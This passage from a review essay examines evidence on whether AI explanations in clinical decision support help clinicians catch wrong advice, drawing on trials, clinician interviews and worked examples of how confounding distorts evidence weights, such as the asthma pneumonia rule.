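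Wang and colleagues tested the graph using language models in place of people. One model played the patient in 30 cases, and another, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each consultation from the patient's point of view, with and without the graph. The paper reports that the graph significantly improved "diagnostic trust", with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 1.82; researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. This would be by far the strongest result in favour of such displays if people had given the ratings.

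On the five-point scale for trust, the average rating rose from 2.10 to 2.70, which is still below the middle. The overall score, an average of five ratings, rose by 0.75. The effect size is this rise divided by how much it varied from case to case, so it is large because the variation was small. The ratings came from one model set to give its most predictable output, so the low variation shows that the model was consistent with itself. With 30 human participants, it would have shown that different people reacted in much the same way. Running another thousand cases would lower the p-value but would not add any human participants.

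The model's ratings could still be informative if they were shown to predict what clinicians do. Wang and colleagues did not test this, and there are reasons to doubt it. The model was told to judge as a patient, whose knowledge and responsibilities differ from a doctor's. The rating task also involved no time pressure, clinical decision or risk to a patient. A model may also rate a consultation higher when it contains more structured information, because that resembles what people write about good explanations. In a related test, the model rated how easily a user could find an acupuncture point with the help of a three-dimensional model of the body. The score rose from 1.63 to 3.50, but no users actually tried to find a point.

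A simulation like this can help designers find missing information or confusing wording before they take up clinicians' time. Wang and colleagues write that a controlled study with practitioners is still necessary. That study would have to measure trust separately for right and wrong diagnoses, which the trust ratings did not do. In a separate test on more than 2,000 patient records, the system's first choice of syndrome was correct only 47% of the time, so a display that raised trust equally in every case would raise it more often in wrong answers than in right ones.

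## Trials of explanations when the AI's advice is sometimes wrong

Unlike the INSITE and trauma trials, several newer experiments included some wrong advice, so they can show whether an explanation helps people reject it. They tested written reasoning, heat maps, similar images or marks on a scan, but not evidence-flow charts. In some of the experiments, the participants were not clinicians.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows why trials need cases in which the AI is wrong, although it included none. In the study, 121 telehealth clinicians in the United States diagnosed strep throat from a short description and a photograph of the throat. For the first four patients, they had the Modified Centor score, a standard rule based on age and on signs such as fever and swollen glands. For the other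 four, they had a prediction from a mock-up AI system. One group also saw accuracy figures for the AI, and another saw similar photographs that the AI had supposedly analysed. A third saw a bar for each of four signs, such as redness or pus, showing how far it counted for or against strep.

Clinicians trusted the AI less than the Centor score but agreed with the AI more often. With the bars, their average trust was 4.62 on a seven-point scale, against 4.95 for the score, yet they agreed with the AI in 63% of cases and with the score in 42%. Part of the difference in agreement arises because the score gave even infected patients only an 11–17% chance of strep, but Gomez and colleagues counted a clinician who then answered "no strep" as disagreeing with it. The clinicians' plans for their patients are a better sign of distrust. For patients without strep, clinicians wanted a confirmatory test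 in 51% of cases with the bars and 30% with the score.

The bars were the format most like an evidence-flow chart, and clinicians who saw them agreed with the AI least. Clinicians who saw similar photographs agreed with it significantly more often, in 76% of cases (p = 0.004). Because the AI was always right, every disagreement was a mistake, so the bars appear to be the worst of the three designs. They could have been the best if some of the advice had been wrong, because the same reluctance to agree could have led clinicians to reject more of the wrong advice.

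### Skin diagnosis by the public and by doctors

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed photographs of skin to 623 members of the public and 153 primary-care doctors. Their preprint reports the results for right and wrong advice separately. *Nature Medicine* published the study under a new title on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics.

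The members of the public judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction, but the researchers randomly varied what came with it: a confidence score, a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, similar images with the predicted diagnosis, or a written explanation. None of these was a flow chart. A language model, GPT-4V, wrote the written explanations for predictions that a different model had made.

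| Shown with the prediction | Change in lay people's accuracy, AI right | Change in lay people's accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Across the four aids, the more an aid helped when the AI was right, the more harm it did when the AI was wrong. One would expect this if lay people took a fuller explanation as a reason to follow the advice, whether or not the advice was good. The differences between neighbouring rows are small and may be due to chance, but the written explanation did significantly more harm than the confidence score when the AI was wrong (p = 0.035).

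Three dermatologists had rated the explanations' quality, so Xu and colleagues could also check whether poor ones persuaded people less. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people who read text still gained about 12 percentage points more than those with heat maps and 9 more than those with similar images. The text rarely described signs that were absent from the photograph. More often, it applied a loose criterion, such as an irregular border, to an unclear or only partly present feature, a judgment that a lay reader could hardly dispute.

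The written explanation still produced the largest gain overall, 7.7 percentage points against 4.8 for the confidence score, because five out of six of the AI's predictions were right. If the changes in the table stayed the same with a better or worse AI, the written explanation would lead to higher accuracy than the confidence score whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. However, this comparison counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad.

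The doctors had a harder task, typing in up to three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of various skin conditions. The AI was right in about 9.5 of the 12 cases on average. Without it, the doctors' first choice was correct 11.5% of the time, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, none of the four aids changed their accuracy much. Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors relied on their own expertise and resisted the wrong advice.

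The result is weaker evidence that doctors resisted the AI's bad advice than it looks, because their accuracy was already so low without it. Suppose 100 doctors see a case that the AI gets wrong, and 11 of them would have diagnosed it correctly on their own. If the other 89 replace their wrong answers with the AI's wrong answer, accuracy stays at 11%, even though 89 doctors have followed bad advice. The public's task had only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to the AI's wrong answer had been right before. Measuring over-reliance among the doctors would require counting how many typed in the AI's wrong diagnosis.

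Xu and colleagues recognise that the two tasks are not comparable, so they also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. A larger share of them were also "deferential", defined as being right only in cases that the AI got right. This fits the idea that expertise protects people, but the definition has a similar flaw. Each participant saw only two or three wrong predictions on average, so a student who ignored the AI completely but misdiagnosed those few cases would count as deferential. The definition may also explain why deferential doctors had been less accurate before they saw the AI, since weaker diagnosticians are less likely to be right when the AI is wrong.

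In the preprint, the doctors gained most from the prediction with a confidence score and least from the written explanation, but the gap of 8.1 percentage points was not significant (p = 0.268). The confidence interval runs from 20.7 points in favour of the confidence score to 4.4 in favour of the written explanation, so the study doesn't show which is better for doctors. A trade-press article, HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, nevertheless reports that clinicians performed best without an explanation.

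The written explanation did clearly help the doctors in one way, by making their confidence in their diagnoses a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with the explanation and 0.08 without any AI (p = 0.018). A doctor who is unsure when she is likely to be wrong can ask for a biopsy or a second opinion, so this could help patients even if her first diagnosis were no more accurate. Among the public, written explanations of wrong predictions made confidence a worse guide to accuracy.

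### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested language-model explanations with 101 radiologists in the United States, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The other three each saw GPT-4's advice in a different text format, with no flow charts: a short answer with little or no reasoning, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

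| | Short answer | Ranked list of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the AI was right (of 20) | 15 | 13 | 16 |
| Right advice followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong advice followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| Gain in accuracy over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |

For the ranked list, the first three rows refer to the top diagnosis. The ranges show results for advice with correct and incorrect reasons. Only the gain for step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

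The radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning followed far less wrong advice than those who saw the ranked list, but about as much as those who saw the short answer. The reasoning therefore does not seem to have helped them catch errors they would otherwise have missed, although Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining it helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. Their accuracy was 7.2 percentage points higher than the short-answer group's (p = 0.040), but the AI had also given them one more right answer in the 20 cases, which could account for up to 5 of those points.

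To separate the effect of the format from the effect of better advice, the researchers adjusted for whether the advice and its reasons were correct. Radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning than with the short answer (p = 0.016). When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three versions were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage. Radiologists were right in 94.0% of those cases with the reasoning, 89.6% with the short answer and 95.8% with the ranked list. With accuracy that high, the advice was presumably right in nearly all of them, so these cases provide little evidence about whether radiologists caught mistakes.

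The results for the ranked list are the most relevant to evidence-flow charts because the list had similar content, with findings for and against each of several candidate diagnoses. In one case, a woman with a mass in a blind eye and tumours in her liver turned out to have a melanoma of the eye. The step-by-step version reached that diagnosis. The ranked list put metastatic carcinoma first, with the liver tumours as supporting evidence, and omitted melanoma. A radiologist who compared the list's five diagnoses would have found good reasons to choose carcinoma, without any reminder to consider melanoma.

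Spitzer and colleagues suggest that lists have this effect in general. Once people see five named options, they may stop looking for a sixth. An evidence-flow chart could have the same effect, since it has no lines leading to a diagnosis it omits. This seems to conflict with the house-price experiment by Le and colleagues. In that experiment, people who saw the evidence for every option were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones. But they had only three possible answers, so none could be missing, and they did not see which one the AI had chosen, whereas the radiologists saw a ranking.

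The comparison between formats is weaker for the list, where the AI gave seven wrong first answers, compared with four in the step-by-step version. The wrong answers were not all to the same cases, and the extra ones in the list may have been unusually tempting. A radiologist also counted as following the advice whenever she gave the AI's diagnosis, even if she would have made the same mistake on her own. The radiologists rated all three formats as about equally helpful.

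### Annotated brain scans

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial from *The Lancet Digital Health* in which the explanation was a set of marks on the scan, not a flow chart. Fifty radiologists and 75 less specialised readers (doctors from other fields and medical trainees) each checked 50 head CT scans for bleeding. They worked under three conditions: without AI, with a prediction alone, and with a prediction plus the marks. The AI was wrong in 20% of cases.

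When the AI was right and marked the scan, the odds of a correct reading were 1.84 times as high as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). Readers were also more confident, and they rated the marked version slightly more useful than the plain prediction. They did not read significantly faster (p = 0.071). The odds ratio compares the marked version with no AI rather than with the plain prediction, so it doesn't show what the marks added. It also covers only right advice. Yesil doesn't report how often readers followed wrong advice with and without the marks, which is needed to judge calibration.

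The main result, which concerns reliance in general, is that both experts and novices lost more accuracy by rejecting right advice than by following wrong advice. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, an abstract that appears to describe the same trial, adds that the participants came from ten countries and that some of them, in Germany, thought aloud or wore eye-tracking equipment as they worked.

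This result depends heavily on how often the AI is right. If its advice is right in 80% of 50 cases, a reader has 40 chances to reject right advice and only ten to follow wrong advice. A reader who rejects 15% of the right advice and follows half of the wrong advice makes six mistakes from under-reliance and five from over-reliance, even though she handles wrong advice much worse. With a less accurate system, over-reliance could cause more of the mistakes. The result still matters for evidence-flow charts, because a chart may be worth having if it leads people to follow right advice more often, even if it doesn't help them notice errors.

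### Puzzles with reasoning that students could check

In these clinical studies, it is hard to know whether a participant could have checked the explanation. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used two kinds of puzzle that differ in this respect. Their participants were university students in science and technology, not clinicians, and none of the explanations was a flow chart. In one kind of puzzle, the students worked out which shape completes a visual pattern. In the other, taken from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, they analysed a short written argument.

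In the first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles in three steps. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose significantly after the explanation (p = 0.010). The explanation therefore made the students more confident but no more accurate, and this did not depend significantly on whether the AI was right.

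In the second experiment, 80 students saw the AI's advice on ten visual puzzles, and 20 others worked without AI. The AI was right on six puzzles and wrong on four. Students who saw a written explanation agreed with 84.2% of the AI's right answers but solved only 16.2% of the puzzles that the AI got wrong. Students who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer agreed with 75.8% of its right answers and solved 37.5% of the puzzles it got wrong. The differences among the four kinds of advice were not significant for either error correction (p = .055) or agreement (p = .210), so these results are not strong evidence for showing probabilities. The written explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI models, so the format may not have caused the difference between the two groups.

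The results were different for the written arguments. Another 80 students, in four groups of 20, answered ten LSAT questions with an AI that was again right on six.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
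| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the language model's explanation had the best result in every column. Its readers followed right advice and corrected wrong advice more often than any other group. They were the only group to do better than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time, but they left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

The gain in overall accuracy is well supported, but the gain in error correction is less certain. Cohen and colleagues report exactly the same test statistic and effect size for both outcomes, which is very unlikely unless one set was copied by mistake. The statistic also seems large for the differences in error correction, since each student saw only four wrong answers.

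A likely reason for the contrast between the two tasks is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the explanation. If the AI misreads a sentence, the student can read it herself. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, she has to turn words back into shapes and positions, which takes effort. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar, but they point out that the experiments also differed in the AI models and the quality of the explanations, so they can't say which difference mattered.

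### Confidence scores, the AI's record and the order of work

A confidence score can help a clinician only if it is lower when the AI is wrong. In the visual puzzles, the AI often divided its probability among several options, so students could see when it was unsure. On the LSAT questions, it often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, and the students who saw the probabilities had the lowest accuracy of the four groups. In the skin study, lay people who saw a confidence score lost 14.6 percentage points of accuracy when the AI was wrong, although the score was the least harmful of the four aids.

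Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the answers would have been if a rule had made some of the decisions for the students. The rule accepted the AI's answer to a visual puzzle when the AI's most probable option was far enough ahead of its second, and otherwise kept the student's answer. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%, but the calculation used the same students' answers, and the researchers did not test the rule on a new group. In a hospital, a rule like this would also accept every error the AI made with high confidence, without anyone checking the AI's reasons.

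Clinicians can also be told how often the AI has been right in the past. In the strep-throat study, the group that saw the AI's accuracy figures trusted it less than the Centor score but agreed with it in 69% of cases. An overall record also doesn't show how often the AI is right when it disagrees with its users, which is mainly what they need to know. In their first experiment, Cohen and colleagues told students that the AI was right about 76% of the time, but the published percentages imply that it was right in 108 of the 206 cases of disagreement, or 52%. The 76% could not show this because it was a rough summary of two AI models' scores from separate tests in which no students took part.

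Students seem to have used their own confidence as a guide instead. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 81.8% of the time if they had been least sure of their own and 35.9% of the time if they had been most sure. This is sensible for people who know when they are right, but it leads people who are confidently wrong to rely on the AI too little.

A team could also keep the explanation the same and change when people see the advice. Xu and colleagues had some participants make a diagnosis before they saw the AI's and showed others the AI's from the start. The order did not significantly change final accuracy for either the public or the doctors. But among doctors who were given written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI first. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before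 they see the AI's. Spitzer and colleagues, however, cite earlier research in which suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect afterwards. Both findings make sense if early advice has more influence, which is helpful when the advice is right but dangerous when it is wrong.

### Do explanations persuade people or help them check?

These results could mean that explanations make advice more persuasive whether or not it is true, or that they help people who can check them and mislead everyone else. The test is whether people who know enough to check an explanation follow wrong advice more often or less often when they are given one.

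The results for lay people fit both accounts, because lay people could not check the explanations. They followed fuller explanations more often, even ones that dermatologists had rated as poor. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes similar behaviour in four experiments on advice outside medicine. If people lacked confidence in their own answers, or saw fixed hints instead of having a conversation, AI advisers were as persuasive when arguing for false claims as for true ones. An evidence-flow chart is more like a fixed hint than a conversation, because the clinician can't argue with it.

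The LSAT results are the best evidence that explanations can help people check an AI's answers. The students could compare each argument with the text, and those who had the language model's explanation corrected more wrong answers than those who had only the AI's answer. They would have corrected fewer if the explanation had just persuaded them to accept the answer. But these were students solving logic puzzles, and the comparison has the statistical problem already mentioned.

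The radiologists fit neither account well. They had the knowledge to check the step-by-step reasoning, yet they followed about as much wrong advice with it as with the short answer. They also followed right advice about as often when the reasoning behind it was faulty (94.0%) as when it was sound (90.8%). If they had been checking the reasoning closely, they should have hesitated more when it was faulty. Perhaps they looked at the images, decided whether the diagnosis was plausible, and paid little attention to the reasons. In that case the explanation would neither mislead experts nor help them much. The ranked list is an exception because radiologists followed most of its wrong advice, but that could be because it directed their attention to the wrong set of diagnoses.

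Experience doesn't reliably protect clinicians either. Ankolekar (2026) cites a prospective study of radiologists reading mammograms, in which an AI's wrong suggestions drew them towards the wrong diagnosis regardless of experience. That result concerns the suggestions themselves, not a flow chart or any other particular explanation. But it suggests that the doctors' apparent resistance in the skin study may not carry over to other tasks.

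A clinician could check the findings in an evidence-flow chart but not the exact weights given to them. In the chest-pain example, the doctor can confirm that the calf is swollen, but she can't tell from the chart whether the line from that finding should be twice as thick as the line from the troponin. Most doctors know roughly from experience how much such findings count, but not precisely enough to notice a moderately wrong weight. The chart should therefore be more useful for catching wrong findings than wrong weights. None of these trials tested that, because they did not compare errors in the AI's input with errors in how it weighed the evidence.

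Doctors who used the same system for months might learn which lines in the chart to distrust, if they found out the correct diagnoses. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people adjusted their reliance to the quality of the advice only when the researchers told them the right answers. An emergency doctor who admits a patient may never hear the final diagnosis, so she could use the chart for a year without finding out how often it misled her.

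## What clinicians say about explanations and trust

Trials can show that clinicians followed wrong advice, but they seldom show why. To find out, researchers interview clinicians, have them think aloud as they work through a case, or give them rating scales. Clinicians can usually say what they want from software and how they use it, but not how accurate they are, because they don't know about the errors they missed. The studies here, all from 2025 and 2026, concern weighted findings shown as lists or bars, heat maps, and written reasoning, and none tested an evidence-flow chart.

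### When clinicians look at the reasons

For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 10 AI experts and 11 Thai radiologists who had used AI on chest X-rays every day for four years. Several radiologists said they read the film and form a diagnosis, then look at the AI's output (usually a heat map and a confidence level) and go back to the film to compare. One said that if the AI marks the area she was already worried about, "then we're done", and that if it marks a different area, she looks there again.

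In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) report on 16 staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers, who tried a prototype that showed a patient's risk of treatment failure, with LIME weights for the factors behind it. The paper reports that participants wanted explanations mostly when the AI's prediction differed from their own, but it quotes only one of them on this point and doesn't report how many shared this view. That participant said they might open the explanation if the AI rated a patient as high-risk and their own estimate was lower, but probably wouldn't if the two matched.

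Other participants wanted more detail. One suggested splitting a 67% risk into 20% for drug use, 15% for missed medication, 15% for homelessness, and so on. LIME weights don't divide a risk this way. The request resembles one of the wrong definitions in the QCancer experiment, that a feature's percentage is its share of the total risk. A designer who gave clinicians the breakdown they asked for could mislead them.

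### Two explanations for one alert

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care what they thought of conflicting explanations. The software warned up to eight hours ahead that a patient was likely to deteriorate. For each of two patients, participants saw two lists of the three main factors behind the warning. Each list came from a different explanation method, and such methods can disagree because they measure different things. For the first patient, one list had the vital sign that triggered the alarm at the top, and the other left it out. For the second, both lists included the triggering vital sign, but in different positions.

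The conflict did not trouble participants much, as long as the alert was right. One senior doctor pointed out that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion. That reasoning suits an alert, because a nurse who receives one will go and see the patient whatever reasons it lists, but it applies less well to a chart of competing diagnoses. If one method drew the thickest line from the swollen calf to pulmonary embolism and another drew it from the troponin to heart attack, the doctor would have reasons for two different treatments.

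Every alert in the study was correct, so the interviews can't show whether conflicting explanations would have made anyone suspicious of a wrong alert. Clinicians on a ward would also be unlikely to discover such a conflict, since software normally shows the result of only one explanation method.

Twelve of the 14 clinicians said their trust depended on whether the system's output matched their own thinking. A senior neonatal doctor preferred the second method because "it fits with my ground truth". It is unclear from the quotation which patient the doctor was discussing. If it was the first patient, the doctor preferred the explanation that had missed the vital sign behind the alarm.

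Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter most at the start and less once clinicians know a tool well. This is plausible, but it is a prediction, because they interviewed each person once and no participant reported having used AI-driven decision support at work. The Thai radiologists had used it at work and still wanted heat maps after four years. They also said they had learned which of the AI's findings to recheck, such as nipple shadows and electrocardiogram leads that it had flagged as disease.

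### Checking the weights against one's own account

The display most like an evidence-flow chart comes from a Danish online mental-health clinic. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed five psychologists, just over half of the clinic's screening team, as they tried a program that uses questionnaire scores and background details to suggest one of four treatments. Bars on the left showed what counted for a treatment and bars on the right showed what counted against it, and users could switch between the four treatments. A separate plot showed the estimated probability of each treatment and the uncertainty of that estimate.

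The psychologists judged four invented patients from their records before looking at the program's suggestions. One patient was afraid of bridges and heights, but his questionnaire totals were all low, and the psychologists found him hard to assess. The program suggested treatment for a specific phobia, and the bars showed that this was mainly because he had answered that he had a phobia. Several psychologists had missed that answer, including one who said, "Oh, didn't see that."

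This is what designers hope such displays will do. The bars led the psychologists to a fact they could confirm in the record within seconds, and that fact changed how they saw the patient. But the program was right about this patient, and a misleading bar might have impressed them just as much.

The clinicians' trust in the program grew as they worked with it, although Kelly and colleagues had given them no figures on its accuracy. One psychologist said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", and added that they might both be wrong. When another psychologist later disagreed with the program about a specific phobia, the disagreement no longer reduced that psychologist's trust. Kelly and colleagues warn that early agreement can encourage confirmation bias, in which people give more weight to evidence that supports what they already believe.

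The psychologists would let the program send clear cases on to an interview, but they still would not let it turn patients away or make a diagnosis. All five objected that it ignored what patients had written in their own words, where the psychologists often find the reason to reject an application. No set of bars could have shown this information, because the program never received it.

### What changes a treatment plan

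Think-aloud studies record what people say while they decide, whereas interviews rely on what they remember or imagine. In a think-aloud study, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) asked 25 doctors training in intensive care to plan treatment for four real, complicated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor had AI help with three of the patients. The researchers treated each display as a set of separate "reasoning cues", such as a risk score, a recommended plan or a note on what other doctors had done for similar patients, and traced how each cue affected the doctor's thinking.

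Doctors who agreed with the AI usually did so because it supported a plan they already had. They rarely accepted a suggestion that went against their first assessment, and did so only after it had led them to a new explanation of the patient's condition. In many other cases they agreed with the AI but said it had made no difference. They may have been right, or it may have influenced them without their noticing.

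One cue listed the features the patient most clearly shared with similar patients, and Sivaraman and colleagues saw no sign that it influenced anyone. A list of the patient's unusual features had more influence. For one woman, it flagged a history of heart-valve disease, which would be a reason to limit fluids, but her notes recorded a recent heart scan that had found no valve disease. Four of the five doctors who saw the flag looked for more evidence and decided she could tolerate more fluid, the opposite of what the AI would have suggested.

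The thickest lines on an evidence-flow chart usually come from findings that fit the leading diagnosis, and an experienced doctor has probably noticed those already. A finding that doesn't fit may be more useful to her, but a chart that shows only supporting evidence leaves it out.

Just naming a treatment also affected what doctors considered. For a man who might have had too much fluid, 12 of the 19 doctors whose display mentioned diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) considered giving them, and nine of those did. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. An evidence-flow chart names several diagnoses, so it could make doctors think of one even if the lines leading to it are thin. Whether that is good depends on the diagnosis, and Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether the doctors' decisions were better.

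### Ratings of trust and ability

Rating surveys reach more people but reveal less about their reasons. For *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of language models' written reasoning, Xu, Wu and colleagues collected analyses of nine clinical cases from several models and from physicians. Each analysis covered what to ask the patient, the diagnosis and the principles of treatment. A first round with 11 physicians produced a list of qualities to judge. Then 37 evaluators with different levels of expertise scored every analysis on each quality and ranked the analyses overall. The researchers combined the scores and rankings into one measure of how capable each model seemed.

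Models with higher scores on standard medical tests seemed more capable to evaluators, but further increases in score made less difference as scores rose. Perhaps the evaluators could not tell a good model from a slightly better one, in which case physicians would tend to trust the two about equally even if one made fewer mistakes. Or perhaps the tests measure things that matter little in practice. The study did not measure whether anyone would have followed the models' advice.

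Trust ratings may depend little on how well a system performs. In the study of the HIV prototype, participants gave the statement "This system is trustworthy" an average of 3.88 out of 5. But the model was not running, and the researchers had told them that the risk levels on the screen were only illustrations, so they had no record of right and wrong predictions on which to base their rating.

When asked directly, clinicians say that performance matters. Six of the 14 Australian participants said that an accurate prediction earned more trust than an accurate explanation, and respondents to the 2016 radiology survey wanted someone to review the system's performance. Eleven of the Australians said that trust comes from repeated use and from seeing patients' outcomes, which a single session with a prototype can't provide.

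Clinicians' trust ratings also may not match their behaviour. In the strep-throat trial, clinicians agreed more often with the advice they trusted less. A clinician rating a prototype has no patient to treat and has time to read the explanation, but on a busy shift she might never open it. One radiologist interviewed by Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong said some doctors accept the AI's answer even when it is wrong, because they are afraid to argue with it. A trust questionnaire could miss this kind of over-reliance.

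### Agreement with one's own reasoning

The Thai radiologists, the Australian intensive-care staff and the Danish psychologists all judged AI partly by whether it agreed with them. This is a sensible way to catch some errors, but it misses wrong answers that look familiar. Any doctor would doubt a chart whose thickest line to pulmonary embolism started from the patient's postcode. A swollen calf and pain on breathing in, however, are textbook signs of a clot in the lungs, so a doctor who didn't know that this patient's calf had been swollen for years would find that the chart matched her own reasoning.

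How much the test misses depends on whether the doctor and the system make the same mistakes. In an invented example, each answers a yes-or-no question about 100 patients and gets 80 right.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Mostly the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 75 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 15 |
| They disagree | 32 | 10 |

If the doctor checks the AI's reasons only when she disagrees with it, she never examines the cases where both are wrong. There are four of these cases if their mistakes are unrelated and 15 if they mostly make the same ones. The system that shares most of her mistakes would seem better to her, because it agrees with her 90% of the time instead of 68%. She would trust it more although it is no more accurate, and she would have fewer chances to catch its errors.

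Systems that learn from clinicians' decisions are especially likely to share their mistakes. The Danish program learned from records in which the "correct" treatment was the one the clinic's psychologists had chosen. One of the five said that it "thinks the same way as a Screener does", which is what its developers had trained it to do. If the team tended to overlook a condition, the program could learn to overlook it too, and its bars would look reasonable to the team. Even its accuracy (0.79, averaged over the four treatments) measures agreement with the psychologists' choices. To find errors that the psychologists and the program share, the clinic would have to compare both with something else, such as whether patients got better.

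## Why an evidence weight does not show a cause

A chart whose weights match the records exactly can still mislead a doctor who uses it to choose a treatment. The thick line from the swollen calf to pulmonary embolism means that an embolism is more probable when the calf is swollen. She could think it means that the swelling causes the embolism, or that reducing the swelling would get rid of the embolism. But the swelling comes from a clot in a leg vein, and a piece of the same clot can travel to the lungs. A tight stocking might reduce the swelling, but the clot in the lungs would still be there.

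The second claim can also be true when the third is false. Forty years of smoking may have caused a man's lung cancer, but quitting now won't remove the tumour. An evidence weight supports only the first claim, because it compares how often a finding occurs in patients with the diagnosis and in patients without it.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried several machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One program learned the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

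The rule was true of the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and that care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk about the case, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner.

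In an invented example, a hospital has records of 1,000 pneumonia patients, 100 of them with asthma. All 100 went to intensive care, and 5% died. Without intensive care, 20% would have died. Among the other 900 patients, 10% died. The chart correctly shows asthma as evidence of low risk. If the hospital acts on the chart and treats its next 100 asthma patients at home, their risk of death rises from 5% to 20%.

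| | Asthma patients in intensive care | Asthma patients at home |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 patients with asthma | 5 | 20 |
| Deaths among 900 other patients | 90 | 90 |
| Share of those who died who had asthma | 5 of 95 | 20 of 110 |
| Share of survivors who had asthma | 95 of 905 | 80 of 890 |
| Weight of asthma as evidence of death | −3.0 decibans | +3.1 decibans |

If the hospital recalculated the weight from the new patients, the line would point the other way and be about as thick as before. Asthma and pneumonia are the same in both columns; only the hospital's policy differs. In a sense asthma did protect the first group, because it got them into intensive care, but it would be a mistake to expect that protection to last without the care.

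Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the original datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. They used a model that people can read because it adds up a separate score for each feature and for a few pairs of features. It again linked asthma to a lower risk of death. A chart of those scores would show the model's arithmetic and would still present asthma as protective. None of the 46 features recorded intensive care, so the chart could not show that this care was the reason for the lower risk.

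The model also gave lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. Patients without a blood urea measurement had lower predicted risk too, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. The evidence weight for the missing test would then reflect a doctor's judgment of the patient, and ordering the test would not make anyone sicker.

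Seeing the scores can help experts find and correct dangerous patterns. The 1990s team had rejected its most accurate models, neural networks, because nobody could tell what other dangerous patterns they had learned. With a readable model, an expert can set the asthma score to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. But someone first has to notice that the score is odd and then know what to replace it with. In the invented example, a score of zero would give asthma patients the same 10% risk as everyone else, which is half their true risk at home. Nobody can work out the right figure from the records, because every asthma patient in them received intensive care.

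### Treatments as signs of severity

Confounding occurs when two things occur together because a third causes both. In hospital records, the third is often the severity of the illness, since sicker patients get more treatment and also have worse outcomes.

Caruana and colleagues also built a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. For one patient, with a predicted chance of about 93%, the six largest contributions all came from drugs, including chemotherapy, steroids and a treatment for nausea. Together they multiplied the predicted odds of readmission by about 4.7, according to the scores in the paper, although its text says they tripled the odds. The doses suggest that the patient has a cancer that isn't responding well, and stopping the drugs would lower the model's prediction without treating the cancer.

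A hypothetical example shows how much confounding can distort a weight. A treatment cuts the risk of death by a quarter in both severely and mildly ill patients, but doctors give it mostly to the severely ill.

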